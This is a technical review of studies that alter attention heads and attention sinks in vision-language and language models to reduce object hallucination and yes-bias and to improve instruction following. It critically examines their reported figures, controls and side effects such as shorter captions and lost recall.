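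In LLaVA-1.5, the VisFlow method cuts system-dominant heads' attention to the system prompt to 40% of its normal strength. It removes all of text-dominant heads' attention to text, but only in the first eight layers, and then renormalises the weights. A separate part of the method multiplies attention to selected image tokens by ten. The table shows what each part contributed with captions limited to 64 tokens.

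| Parts switched on | Captions with a false object | Named objects that are false | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.8% | 59.1% |
| Both kinds of head | 16.0% | 4.8% | 56.7% |
| Image tokens | 16.0% | 5.3% | 58.4% |
| Image tokens and text-dominant heads | 12.0% | 4.0% | 60.1% |
| Image tokens and system-dominant heads | 18.0% | 6.4% | 61.1% |
| All | 15.0% | 3.8% | 63.1% |

With the full method, captions mentioned fewer false objects and more real ones, but the head changes alone lowered recall by 2.4 points. In MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, which received only the head changes, recall fell by about 1.4 points each, while the share of captions with a false object fell by 7 points.

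Tang and colleagues also zeroed four heads of each type. Removing system-dominant heads left the share of captions with a false object at 20%, as did removing random heads, which fits the view that attention to system tokens often has little effect. Removing text-dominant heads lowered the share only to 19%, but removing those in early layers lowered it to 15%. This suggests that some early heads contribute to these errors, but it doesn't show that their attention to text is the reason, because the researchers don't say whether the random heads came from the same early layers.

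VisFlow also raised LLaVA's F1 score on the hardest POPE questions from 73.5 to 84.4. (F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of positive answers that are right.) However, the POPE and caption results came from different settings. The researchers multiplied attention to the image's sink tokens by 20 for POPE, but cut it to 0.4 of its normal strength for captions.

The VisFlow paper doesn't report caption length, but one of its examples shows why it would be useful. LLaVA's normal description of a bathroom includes a mirror, a towel, a bottle and a cup. With VisFlow, the description names only a toilet and a sink, and says that the toilet, the sink and the room are each "ready for use".

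### Suppressing heads that attend least to the image

SPIN, Sarkar and colleagues' method, chooses which heads to suppress at each new token. It ranks the heads in each layer by their attention scores for the image and multiplies the outputs of the lowest-ranked ones by a factor α, which is zero or close to it. The share of heads it suppresses ranges from 2% in Qwen2.5-VL to 45% in Shikra, an older open model.

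| Model | Captions with a false object | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, α = 0.08 | 44.4% → 26.4% | 77.8 → 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, α = 0.01 | 44.4% → 16.6% | 77.8 → 74.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.4% → 29.2% | 78.9 → 79.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 46.2% → 29.6% | 76.5 → 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8% → 30.6% | 75.7 → 74.7 |

F1 can stay steady while recall falls, because precision rises as false objects disappear. If precision here is the share of named objects that are real, recall in LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from about 70% to 67% under the gentler setting and to about 62% under the harsher one. GPT-4o's ratings of the same model's captions show a similar trade-off, with accuracy rising from 6.50 to 7.19 on a scale of 1 to 10 and detail falling from 6.83 to 6.12.

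General ability held up better. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.4 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, both with and without SPIN, and its MME scores rose slightly with SPIN. But Qwen2.5-VL's score on the reasoning part of MME fell from 591 to 553.

It is less clear that SPIN works by removing heads that ignore the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 17.4% of captions contained a false object when heads were ranked by their attention to the image, and 17.6% did when they were ranked by their attention to all tokens, including text. The choice of ranking still matters, since suppressing 25% of heads according to the size of their key vectors left the share at 44.6%.

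Most of the effect in this model also depends on the first three layers. When SPIN skipped them, the share rose from 17.4% to 42.0%, close to the 44.4% without SPIN. Tang and colleagues found influential early heads too, but the hallucination heads in the same LLaVA model are mostly in middle and later layers. The contrast score could explain the difference, because it leaves out an early head that makes real and false objects more likely by the same amount. Suppressing such a head would reduce the number of both real and false objects in captions.

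### Shorter captions and lower scores

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, tested the side effects of suppression by switching off 15% of the heads in every layer of LLaVA-7B. Switching off the heads that attend most to the image roughly doubled the hallucination rate. Switching off the heads that attend least to it reduced the rate, but the captions became shorter and F1 fell.

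Suppressing heads in every layer may disable some that work properly, since even a good layer has lowest-ranked heads. D-LEAF is designed to avoid this by intervening only in layers where attention to the image is unusually spread out. There, it replaces most of a weak head's image attention with that of the best head in the layer. It halved the share of LLaVA's captions with a false object, from 47.1% to 23.4%, but F1 still fell from 77.2 to 74.9 despite the more careful choice of layers. In InstructBLIP, another open model, correcting more heads made the replies much shorter.

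A shorter caption can score better on CHAIR without being better grounded in the image, because it has fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose each object a model names has a 5% chance of being false. A caption that names twelve objects then has a 46% chance of containing at least one false object, compared with 26% for a caption that names six. The share of named objects that are false stays at 5% in this example, but in practice shortening the caption lowers that share too if false objects tend to come late.

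In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) report figures that show how large this effect is. They capped the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions at 128 or 64 tokens. The lower cap shortened the average caption from 84 to 50 words. It also cut the share of captions with a false object from 51.3% to 28.0%, and the share of named objects that were false from 17.9% to 10.7%. AD-HH reduced the share of captions with a false object in the same model from 51.8% to 29.6%, which is no larger a drop. AD-HH may well achieve this in a better way than by shortening captions, but we can't tell without caption lengths or recall.

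Suppressing these heads doesn't always shorten captions. SPIN made MiniGPT-4 repeat itself, which raised the average caption length from 84 to 321. A strong repetition penalty cut it to about 45. With a milder penalty, captions averaged 100, and 19.2% of them contained a false object, compared with 31.4% for the unmodified model. Brevity can't explain that improvement, because these captions were longer than the unmodified model's. However, F1 fell from 70.6 to 68.9.

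Sandhu and colleagues also tested their own intervention on 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They picked heads whose attention to the image dropped around the words for false objects and whose removal most changed the probability of those words. They then trained only these heads, to make human-written captions more likely relative to the model's own hallucinated ones. While the model wrote, they also lowered the scores of object words whenever the 32 heads gave less than 8% of their attention to the image.

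The share of captions with a false object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, but average length fell from 61 to 30 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. Training random heads from the same layers gave no improvement, so the choice of heads mattered. But the human captions were short, and the chosen heads may just be the ones through which the model most easily learns to write briefly. Without the training, the penalty on object words didn't shorten captions, but it lowered the share with a false object only to 31.0%.

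At a cap of 128 tokens, the full method produced captions of 44 words, and 21.5% of them contained a false object. The unmodified model's captions under the 64-token cap are a fairer comparison than its 84-word ones because they are closer in length, averaging 50 words. The rate was 28.0% for those shorter captions and 51.3% for the 84-word ones.

SPIN did poorly in the same tests. With captions capped at 64 tokens, it slightly raised the share containing a false object, from 28.0% to 30.3%. With a cap of 128, it lowered the share only from 51.3% to 47.5%. This conflicts with the large gains Sarkar and colleagues reported, and with those Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured when they ran SPIN on LLaVA (from 47.1% to 29.0%). The cap is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the unmodified model made many mistakes within 128 tokens. SPIN also shortened the captions by only six words at that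 cap, so it may have been running at a weaker setting.

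## Attention to the system prompt and the habit of answering yes

Many vision-language models answer yes too often to yes-or-no questions. On HallusionBench, which covers optical illusions, charts and similar images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 90% of the questions, although yes was the right answer to only 42%. The usual explanation is that the model attends too little to the image. Chan and colleagues tested another explanation, that the system tokens take attention away from both the image and the question.

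### Two explanations for excess yes answers

According to the image-centred explanation, weak attention to the image causes the extra yes answers. If so, moving attention to the image from any other part of the input should reduce them.

According to the system-mediated explanation, attention to the system tokens leaves too little for the image and the question, and it is redundant, so removing it does no harm. If this is right, the best remedy is to take attention from the system tokens, and giving that attention to the question should help too.

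Chan and colleagues compared the two on six benchmarks of paired questions, where a small change in the picture or the wording changes the right answer from yes to no. A model that always answers yes gets half of the questions right but never both questions in a pair.

### Moving attention and removing it

Their main intervention, proportional redistribution, sets attention to the system tokens to zero and divides it between the image and the question according to how much each already had:

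a′ᵣ = aᵣ + aₛ × aᵣ / (a_image + a_question)

Here aₛ is the attention on the system tokens and aᵣ is the attention on the part that receives it. They also tried removing the system attention without replacing it, and moving all of it to only one of the other parts. With invented starting weights, these changes look like this:

| | System | Image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
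| Removal alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All to the image | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All to the question | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removal alone takes away only the system tokens' contribution, which may be very small if their value vectors are small. Redistribution also makes the contributions of the image and the question 3.3 times as large. In a head that gives 0.95 of its attention to system tokens, those contributions would become 20 times as large. If sinks let a head do nothing, redistribution gives the largest boost to the heads that were contributing least.

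### Results in the last quarter of LLaVA

Chan and colleagues applied proportional redistribution to layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last quarter of the model.

| Benchmark | True share of yes | Yes-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% |
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% |
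| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% |
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% |
| MME | 50% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% |

Accuracy rose on every benchmark except MME. On HallusionBench, the share of pairs with both answers right also rose, from 9.8% to 19.1%. Removing the system tokens' contribution without amplifying the rest of the input left accuracy there at 45.7% and the yes-rate at 89.3%. The benefit therefore came from the amplification, and the system tokens' own contribution was not what made the model say yes.

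Where the attention went also mattered. On HallusionBench, accuracy was 58.0% when all the system attention went to the question and 51.5% when it all went to the image. Sending it to the question also worked better on the other benchmarks except MME, although the difference on BEAF was negligible. These results are hard to explain if only the image lacks attention.

Moving attention from the question to the image helped much less, giving 47.2% on HallusionBench. Chan and colleagues take this as further support for their account, but the comparison is uneven because the system tokens usually receive more attention than the question, so there is more to move. With the invented weights, moving the system tokens' share raises attention to the image from 0.10 to 0.80, while moving the question's share raises it only to 0.30.

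By the paper's definitions, attention to the image in these layers is both redundant and insufficient. Moving all of it elsewhere hardly changed accuracy on HallusionBench, but increasing it helped. One possible reason is that the question's tokens already contain much of the image information needed to answer. Vankadaru and DuTell found that visual evidence reached the answer position before the last quarter of the layers in the models they studied. If the same is true here, extra attention to the question could also pass on information about the image, so any gain from moving attention there would be weaker evidence about which part of the input had received too little.

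The effect was confined to late layers. Redistributing attention in the first half of the model lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks, and doing so in the third quarter gave no consistent gain. Moving more than 30% of a part's attention in all layers at once tended to make the model collapse.

### Better vision or more no answers

Chan and colleagues attribute the drop on MME to the kind of detail its questions require. Many ask whether a picture shows a particular landmark, artwork or type of scene, which a model can often judge from a general impression. The other benchmarks test small differences, such as whether zebras are striped or "striped-and-spotted". The researchers suggest that system attention makes the model more likely to rely on coarse, blended representations of the image and text, and that the model falls back on answering yes when those aren't enough.

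Results on the POPE questions about objects were similarly divided. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% when the absent objects suited the scene, but fell from 88.0% to 87.8% when they were common objects and from 90.4% to 88.7% when they were chosen at random.

There is a simpler explanation, which is that redistribution makes the model readier to say no. The accuracies and yes-rates in the paper are enough to work out how often it said yes to objects that were present and to objects that were absent:

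| Absent objects | Yes when present | Yes when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Suit the scene | 90% → 81% | 26% → 10% |
| Common | 90% → 81% | 14% → 5% |
| Random | 90% → 81% | 9% → 3% |

The model lost the same share of correct yes answers each time, so whether accuracy rose or fell depended on how many false yes answers there were to remove. MME also fits this pattern. The model already said yes too rarely there, and redistribution cut its correct yes answers from 71% to 52% of the questions where yes was right, while its false yes answers fell only from 13% to 6%.

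The HallusionBench results look less impressive given that a program that always answered no would score 57.8%. That is better than the 53.3% after proportional redistribution and almost as good as the 58.0% from moving everything to the question. In signal detection theory, d′ measures the ability to tell two cases apart separately from a general lean towards one answer. Calculated from the paper's figures, d′ rose only from 0.22 to 0.26 on HallusionBench and fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on Winoground. This calculation assumes that every reply was yes or no and that the evidence in both cases follows normal distributions with equal spread. Redistribution therefore seems mainly to correct the model's lean, which is useful against a yes-bias but is a weaker result than improving the model's ability to distinguish finer detail.

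Two of Chan and colleagues' own tests support the simpler explanation. On NaturalBench questions that ask the model to choose between options A and B, redistribution raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, although better access to detail should have helped there too. In another test, they showed the model a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. Redistribution changed its answer from yes to no, but its explanation described the picture as unusual both times.

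Their most direct evidence for the coarse-detail account is that image and text vectors became less similar after redistribution, with average cosine similarity on HallusionBench falling from 0.127 to 0.087. It fell about as much on MME, where accuracy got worse. The drop may also have another cause. According to the survey of earlier work in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), attention sinks can add a shared direction to the vectors of all tokens. Removing that direction would make image and text vectors less similar even if neither gained any detail.

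Chan and colleagues didn't compare redistribution with a simple control, which would lower the logit of "yes" by a constant until the model answered yes as often as it did after redistribution. If accuracy rose just as much with this control, the extra attention to the image and the question would explain little of the improvement.

### Which tokens and which models

The experiment doesn't identify any individual heads. Chan and colleagues changed all 256 heads in eight layers together, because testing them individually would have taken too much computing power. A few heads could be responsible for the whole effect, or it could be spread over most of them.

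It also can't show whether the system prompt matters. The system tokens include the start token, so the results may reflect attention sinks rather than the developer's instructions. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) provides some evidence that sinks can replace one another. Pruning the sink tokens in the image shifted attention to sinks in the system prompt, and performance stayed stable. Blocking the start token and the words of the system prompt in separate runs would show which one matters for the yes-bias.

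The results also depend on the model. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later model with better training data and higher image resolution, redistribution raised accuracy on HallusionBench from 47.6% to 52.9%, but lowered accuracy on MME from 75.7% to 40.6%, which is worse than guessing. The model answered yes to 21% of the MME questions. If all its other answers had been a clear no, it could have scored this low only by saying yes mostly to the wrong questions. More likely, many of its replies were neither yes nor no.

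LLaVA-1.5-13B gained little from proportional redistribution, and its yes-rate rose on three of five benchmarks. Moving all the system attention to either the image or the question still helped, raising accuracy on HallusionBench from 50.9% to about 61%. It is odd that both of these transfers worked when dividing the attention between the two did not. (The captions for the one-way transfers give layers 25 to 32, but this model has 40 layers, so those tests may have missed its last quarter.)

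In Qwen2-VL-7B, redistribution raised accuracy by less than half a percent on four benchmarks, left it unchanged on Winoground and lowered it slightly on MME. Chan and colleagues point out that moving the question's attention to the image did worse, as their account predicts. But the gains from redistribution are so small that there is little effect in Qwen for their account to explain.

### System attention measured head by head

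In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured attention to the system tokens in each head of LLaVA-1.5. They used 1,000 outputs with hallucinations and 1,000 without. They counted the start token as a system token.

Total attention to the image hardly differed between the two groups, which counts against the simplest explanation based on the image. Attention to the system tokens seemed more informative. For each head, the researchers calculated an AUC, the chance that a random hallucinated output has more system attention than a random faithful one (0.5 is no better than guessing). They then took a weighted sum of the heads' system attention, with larger weights for heads whose AUC was further from 0.5 and negative weights for heads that attended more to the system tokens in faithful outputs. This combined score had an AUC of 0.82 at the latest token and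 0.76 when averaged over the last 32 text tokens.

These figures are less convincing than they look, because the researchers appear to have set the weights and tested the score on the same outputs. If the model's 1,024 heads were independent and unrelated to hallucination, this procedure would still produce an AUC of about 0.84 with 2,000 outputs. Real heads are correlated, which should reduce the inflation, but the score needs to be tested on new outputs. The comparison with image attention is also uneven, because image attention was measured as an unweighted average over all heads.

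Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that system attention causes hallucinations, since a head may fall back on a sink when it finds nothing useful in the picture. The more important part of the study is therefore the intervention, a method called Fox:

1. Score each head by its attention to the system tokens multiplied by how widely it spreads its attention over the image.
2. In layers 2 to 13, take the 45% of heads in each layer with the highest scores and subtract a large constant from all their attention scores before the softmax.
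3. Add the logits from this altered run to those from a normal run, giving the altered run more weight when the two nearly agree.

The second step subtracts the same number from every score, which would leave the softmax unchanged in exact arithmetic. It has an effect only because computers round numbers. Subtracting a large enough constant erases small differences between the scores, though very large differences can survive. This affects the head's attention to the image and the question as well as to the system tokens, so any benefit can't be credited to reduced system attention alone.

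With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, Fox lowered the share of LLaVA's captions with a false object from 50.9% to 42.6%. Average accuracy over the three kinds of POPE question rose by 1.5 points with greedy decoding and 4.5 points with random sampling. The larger gain is probably inflated, because adding the two runs' logits makes the model's choices less random when the runs agree. Switching from random sampling to greedy decoding without Fox raised average accuracy by 3.3 points.

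Yu and colleagues also found that changing their chosen heads worked better on POPE than changing random ones, across the numbers of heads they tried. This is reasonable evidence that the score identifies heads worth changing. It doesn't show that the system-prompt half of the score is responsible for the advantage, since a head also needs widely spread image attention to rank highly.

The two studies disagree about which layers to change, although both used LLaVA-1.5. Yu and colleagues found that changing late layers helped less than changing early and middle ones, while Chan and colleagues found gains only in the last quarter of the layers. Both could be right because the interventions are so different. Removing all attention to the system prompt from early layers removes the attention sink in every head there, whereas Fox changes fewer than half of the heads in each layer and combines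 the result with that of an unaltered run.

### Sinks as protection

Some researchers argue that sinks protect the model. Chan and colleagues cite one such study, Liang and Cai's *Not Errors but Guardians* (2026). It tested sinks among the system tokens by zeroing the attention they receive, but largely did not address whether these sinks cause hallucinations.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests why sinks might be useful. When a head mixes information from other tokens into the current one, the tokens' vectors can become more alike, and too much mixing would make them hard to distinguish. A head that attends to the first token mixes in less from the others. Chan and colleagues cite the same work for the idea that the start token encourages image and text to blend, which is close to the opposite of its argument. For language models, *Attention Sinks* also reports that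 sinks are critical to performance, particularly when developers compress a model.

This view would explain why redistributing attention in LLaVA's early layers does harm, since mixing there affects every later layer. Mixing in the last few layers affects fewer, so a sink could be necessary early on but expendable near the output.

Researchers are also divided on whether to weaken or strengthen sinks within the image. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* cites several studies that improved performance by moving attention from these sinks to more relevant regions. In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues instead try to reduce hallucination by strengthening image sinks in early layers.

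The start token may also be more useful if it carries information about the prompt. It normally can't attend to the rest of the prompt because it comes first. *BOS Summary* lifts this restriction in a single layer, so that the start token's vector includes information from the image and the question. Later tokens then attended to it less and to the rest of the prompt more. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned step by step, the change raised its POPE accuracy from 88.1% to 89.3% and its average over four benchmarks from 77.3% to 78.6%. The gains are small, and POPE accuracy fell slightly in Gemma-3-12B, but the change didn't require removing the attention sink.

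### Tests in text-only models

Vision-language models probably inherit their sinks from the language models inside them. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that sink tokens in the image have unusually large values in the same vector dimensions as sinks in the underlying language model. More than 90% of these image tokens lay in the background. If surplus attention to sinks causes mistakes, text-only models should make some of the same mistakes.

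In *ZeroTuning*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) scaled attention to the start token in Llama-3.1-8B. A factor of zero would be equivalent to proportional redistribution for that one token. Whether it helped to reduce or increase this attention depended on the task. Reducing it improved accuracy on logic problems and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, while increasing it improved accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive.

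When the researchers increased a single head's attention to the start token by half, accuracy also rose for some heads and fell for others, and the proportion of each kind varied by task. Adjusting only the more common kind worked better than adjusting every head. When they chose the heads and the scaling factor on validation examples for each task, average accuracy on seven classification tasks rose from 59.6% to 71.3%. Changes to early and middle layers usually helped more than changes to deep ones, which agrees better with Fox than with the results from the last quarter of LLaVA's layers.

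Han and colleagues also tested an earlier method that reduces attention to sinks other than the first token. It raised accuracy on film reviews from 73.2% to 85.0% but lowered it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 69.6% to 58.6%.

These accuracy figures don't show whether Llama said yes too often to begin with. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for the yes-bias in text-only models as future work. BoolQ would be a convenient place to start, because a researcher could scale down attention to the start token and count wrong yes and wrong no answers separately.

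## Heads that instruction following depends on

Some system prompts are formalities, such as "You are a helpful assistant", but others contain rules, such as "Always respond in French". A model has to attend to a rule to follow it, so weakening the heads that attend to prompts could make the model worse at following instructions. Researchers have located heads that models use to follow instructions, imitate a user's style and look up facts in long documents, and switching these heads off usually impairs the corresponding ability. Only one study has measured an overlap between these heads and the ones that cause over-attention, so it is mostly unknown whether they are the same heads.

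### Focal heads for system instructions

In *Don't Forget the Enjoin* (2025), Shi, Wan and colleagues studied prompts that contain a system instruction, a user instruction and a task. The two instructions conflict when no reply can satisfy both, as when the system prompt requires French and the user asks for English. In these cases, models often follow the user's instruction. The researchers looked for "focal heads", the heads whose attention changes most when the instructions conflict.

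Some of the same researchers give a full formula for this kind of score in *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It compares a head's attention weights on a conflicting prompt with its weights on a matched prompt without a conflict:

S = w₁ × (total change in weights) + w₂ × (1 − cosine similarity) + w₃ × (average KL divergence)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The researchers average each measure over many prompts and rescale it before adding them up.

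Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the system prompt, 0.3 to the user's message and 0.2 to other text, and a conflict changes these weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If we treat each part as one token, the three measures come to 0.60, 0.22 and 0.24. They would be the same if the weights had changed in reverse, with attention moving from the user's message to the system prompt. The score therefore can't distinguish heads that shift attention away from the system prompt from heads that shift attention toward it. It also involves no ablation, so a high score doesn't show that a head affects the reply.

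The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B. Wan and colleagues call these middle layers, but Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so layers 19 to 23 are roughly in its last third.

Shi and colleagues then fine-tune only the focal heads with a method called FocalLoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the heads' query and key weights and uses a loss that rewards attention to the system tokens. This changes which tokens the heads attend to, but not what they carry over from each token. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, training 0.0188% of the parameters (about 1.5 million) raised compliance with system instructions by a reported 35.52%. That would be a large gain from so few trained parameters, but it supports the choice of heads only if the same training on random heads does worse.

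### An outside test of the method

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, tested FocalLoRA on five other models and found no such gain. They used 200 test prompts, half of which had a user request that conflicted with the system prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the system prompt and, separately, for how well it met the user's request. These are the scores on the conflicting prompts before and after the training:

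| Model | Follows system prompt | Meets user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.26 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.28 → 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.18 |

General knowledge hardly changed. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.5% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, before the training and 59.2% after it.

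Chen, Luo and colleagues used different models, prompts and scoring from the original, so their test isn't a replication. They were also comparing FocalLoRA with their own method, which gave them less reason to tune FocalLoRA carefully. Still, compliance didn't rise in any of the five models, so the 35.52% gain may depend heavily on the original setup.

HIPO trains the whole model by reinforcement learning. It rewards replies that meet the user's request and adds a penalty whenever average compliance with the system prompt falls below 0.7. On conflicting prompts, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance from 0.56 to 0.70 and its score for meeting the user's request from 0.26 to 0.47. But attention to the system prompt, measured in the heads that attend furthest back, rose only from 82.2% to 82.7%, so most of the improvement probably came from how the model used the instruction rather than how much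 it attended to it.

Raising attention directly had little effect in the same tests. Split-Softmax, an earlier method that amplifies attention to the system prompt while the model generates text, changed compliance on conflicting prompts by between −0.06 and +0.01. This result fits poorly with the theory in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), which treats a prompt as a set of competing rules. In that theory, a model breaks an instruction when other text outweighs it, and adding a constant to the instruction's attention scores (attention scaling with a factor above 1) should restore the balance. Such a boost can help only if the failure is caused by the heads' weak attention to the instruction.

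### Moving weights from a tuned model to its base

A head can matter for instruction following without having learned anything new during instruction tuning, since it may just pass on a signal from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version:

1. Run the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to write only in capital letters, and average the difference between the two running totals at a chosen layer. This gives a direction that represents the instruction.
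2. Run the base model on a prompt with the instruction and measure how closely its running total matches that direction.
3. Copy the weights of one component from the tuned model into the base model, run the same prompt and measure the match again.

If s is the match, the component's score is:

E = (s_patched − s_base) / (s_tuned − s_base)

A score of 0.2 means the component's weights alone close a fifth of the gap between the two models. For heads, the researchers copied only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share key and value weights.

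The researchers expected copying components' weights to reveal the source of the new behaviour, and the highest scores were mostly in early-layer neurons, the individual units of the MLPs, rather than in attention heads. When they copied components' outputs instead, heads in the middle layers scored highly. Ablating a few of these heads sharply reduced the model's success at writing in capitals, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little of it. The heads are therefore necessary for carrying the instruction forward but not sufficient to produce the behaviour. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' weight-copying test, which left caving unchanged.

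The critical heads in the tuned model give "substantially more" attention to instruction tokens than the matching heads in the base model, and more than random heads in the same model. The paper shows this in a chart but gives no number in its discussion. Heads that pass on instructions would be expected to attend to them more, but the ablation is better evidence that the model needs these heads.

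Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied six kinds of instruction, including avoiding commas, adding a title and putting the reply in quotation marks, and found limited overlap among the heads that mattered most for each. A side-effect test that uses only one kind of instruction could therefore miss damage to the model's ability to follow the others.

Testing components one at a time may also understate the damage. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from a prompt and inserted the vector that OLMo-2 had computed at the instruction's last token. Inserting the vectors from two layers together improved the rank of the right answer by more than the sum of the improvements from inserting each alone.

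### Heads that choose the source the user asked for

Some attention heads are necessary for vision-language models to follow instructions about which source to use. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a passage that supported different answers, then told them which one to rely on. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, information from both sources collected at the instruction tokens. Blocking attention from those tokens to the sources made the models much less likely to use the specified source, while blocking the reply's direct attention to the sources had little effect.

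The early layers copied information from both sources without favouring either. In later layers, a small number of heads strengthened the answer from the source the user named. Blocking 5% of the identified heads badly damaged the models' ability to follow these instructions. Amplifying such heads corrected up to about 60% of the cases where a model had used the wrong source.

Blocking the heads barely changed scores on three general benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests instruction following. But IFEval mostly checks the form of a reply, such as its length or punctuation, so it can't show whether a model still obeys "answer from the text". A model whose text-reading heads are suppressed to reduce hallucination could therefore score well on IFEval even if it had become worse at using a document when the user asked it to.

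### Preference heads

Instructions can also be implicit. If a prompt includes a user's past writing, a model may be expected to imitate the style. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that do this by masking one head at a time and measuring how much less likely the user's real text became:

PCS = average of [loss with the head masked − loss of the intact model]

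Here the loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the user wrote. A positive score means that the head made those tokens more likely.

This score can't distinguish personal style from general language ability, because masking a head that the model needs for grammar would make anyone's text less likely. A stricter version would subtract the effect of masking the same head when the model isn't given the user's past writing.

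The top heads hardly overlapped between users, which suggests that they aren't just general language heads. But an unreliable search would also find different heads each time. Searching twice for the same user, once on each half of the examples, would help tell these explanations apart.

The researchers didn't want to suppress preference heads, so they exaggerated their effect. At each token, they ran the model with and without the heads and combined the logits:

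ℓ′ = (1 + γ) ℓ_intact − γ ℓ_masked

A larger γ pushes the text further towards whatever the heads contribute. Replacing the chosen heads with random ones consistently made the results worse. Results against three other decoding methods were mixed. With Llama-3-8B, the method's headlines overlapped slightly more with the user's real news headlines than the best rival's did (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.179 against 0.177), but its titles for scholarly papers overlapped much less with the real ones (0.324 against 0.401). On 100 headlines, human judges preferred the method 40 times and one rival 34 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

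### Retrieval heads

The clearest evidence that weakening prompt-reading heads can cause hallucination is also the oldest. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. The sentence might recommend a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head scored a point for each word of the sentence that it attended to most strongly at the moment the model wrote that word:

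retrieval score = (tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied) / (all tokens of the hidden sentence)

In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Scores in base models and their tuned versions correlated above 0.8, so these heads, like those behind caving, mostly existed before tuning.

The researchers then masked heads while testing the models on new hidden sentences. As they masked more retrieval heads, the models first left out details, such as the park, and later invented answers, such as going to the beach. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less harm.

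Mistral-7B also needed these heads for more realistic tasks. Masking them lowered its F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Masking them hardly affected questions answered directly from memory, but it clearly hurt step-by-step reasoning, because the model has to look back at the question and its own earlier steps. Methods such as AD-HH, which cut some heads' attention to the question and the reply so far, could do similar harm if they affect the same heads, and short yes-or-no benchmarks would be unlikely to show it.

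When the models hallucinated, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as induction heads do when they find no earlier copy.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes RetMask, a method for improving how a model handles long texts. RetMask collects the model's answers with and without its retrieval heads, then uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the answers it gave with the heads intact.

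### Overlap with the heads behind over-attention

Kukreja and colleagues compared the 20 strongest intrusion heads, which contribute less to the right answer when irrelevant text is present, with the 20 strongest retrieval heads in each of five models. The two lists shared between three and six heads. They describe the groups as largely distinct, which is fair, but random lists of this size would share fewer than one head on average. A developer who switched off all 20 intrusion heads would also lose some of the strongest retrieval heads.

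To avoid this, they excluded retrieval heads from the ten or so heads whose attention they blocked, and the models kept most of the benefit of text that contained the answer. A broader intervention was much less selective. They replaced the last-token outputs of all heads in a block of middle layers with outputs from a run without the added text. This restored 41% to 90% of the support that the right answer had lost to irrelevant text, but also removed 45% to 87% of the support it had gained from helpful text.

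No study seems to have made the same comparison for focal heads, preference heads or the heads found with weight patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, the focal heads cluster in layers 18 to 22, and L18H28, the most influential head that reads a user's hint, is also in that range. This is only weak evidence of an overlap, because those five layers contain 160 heads.

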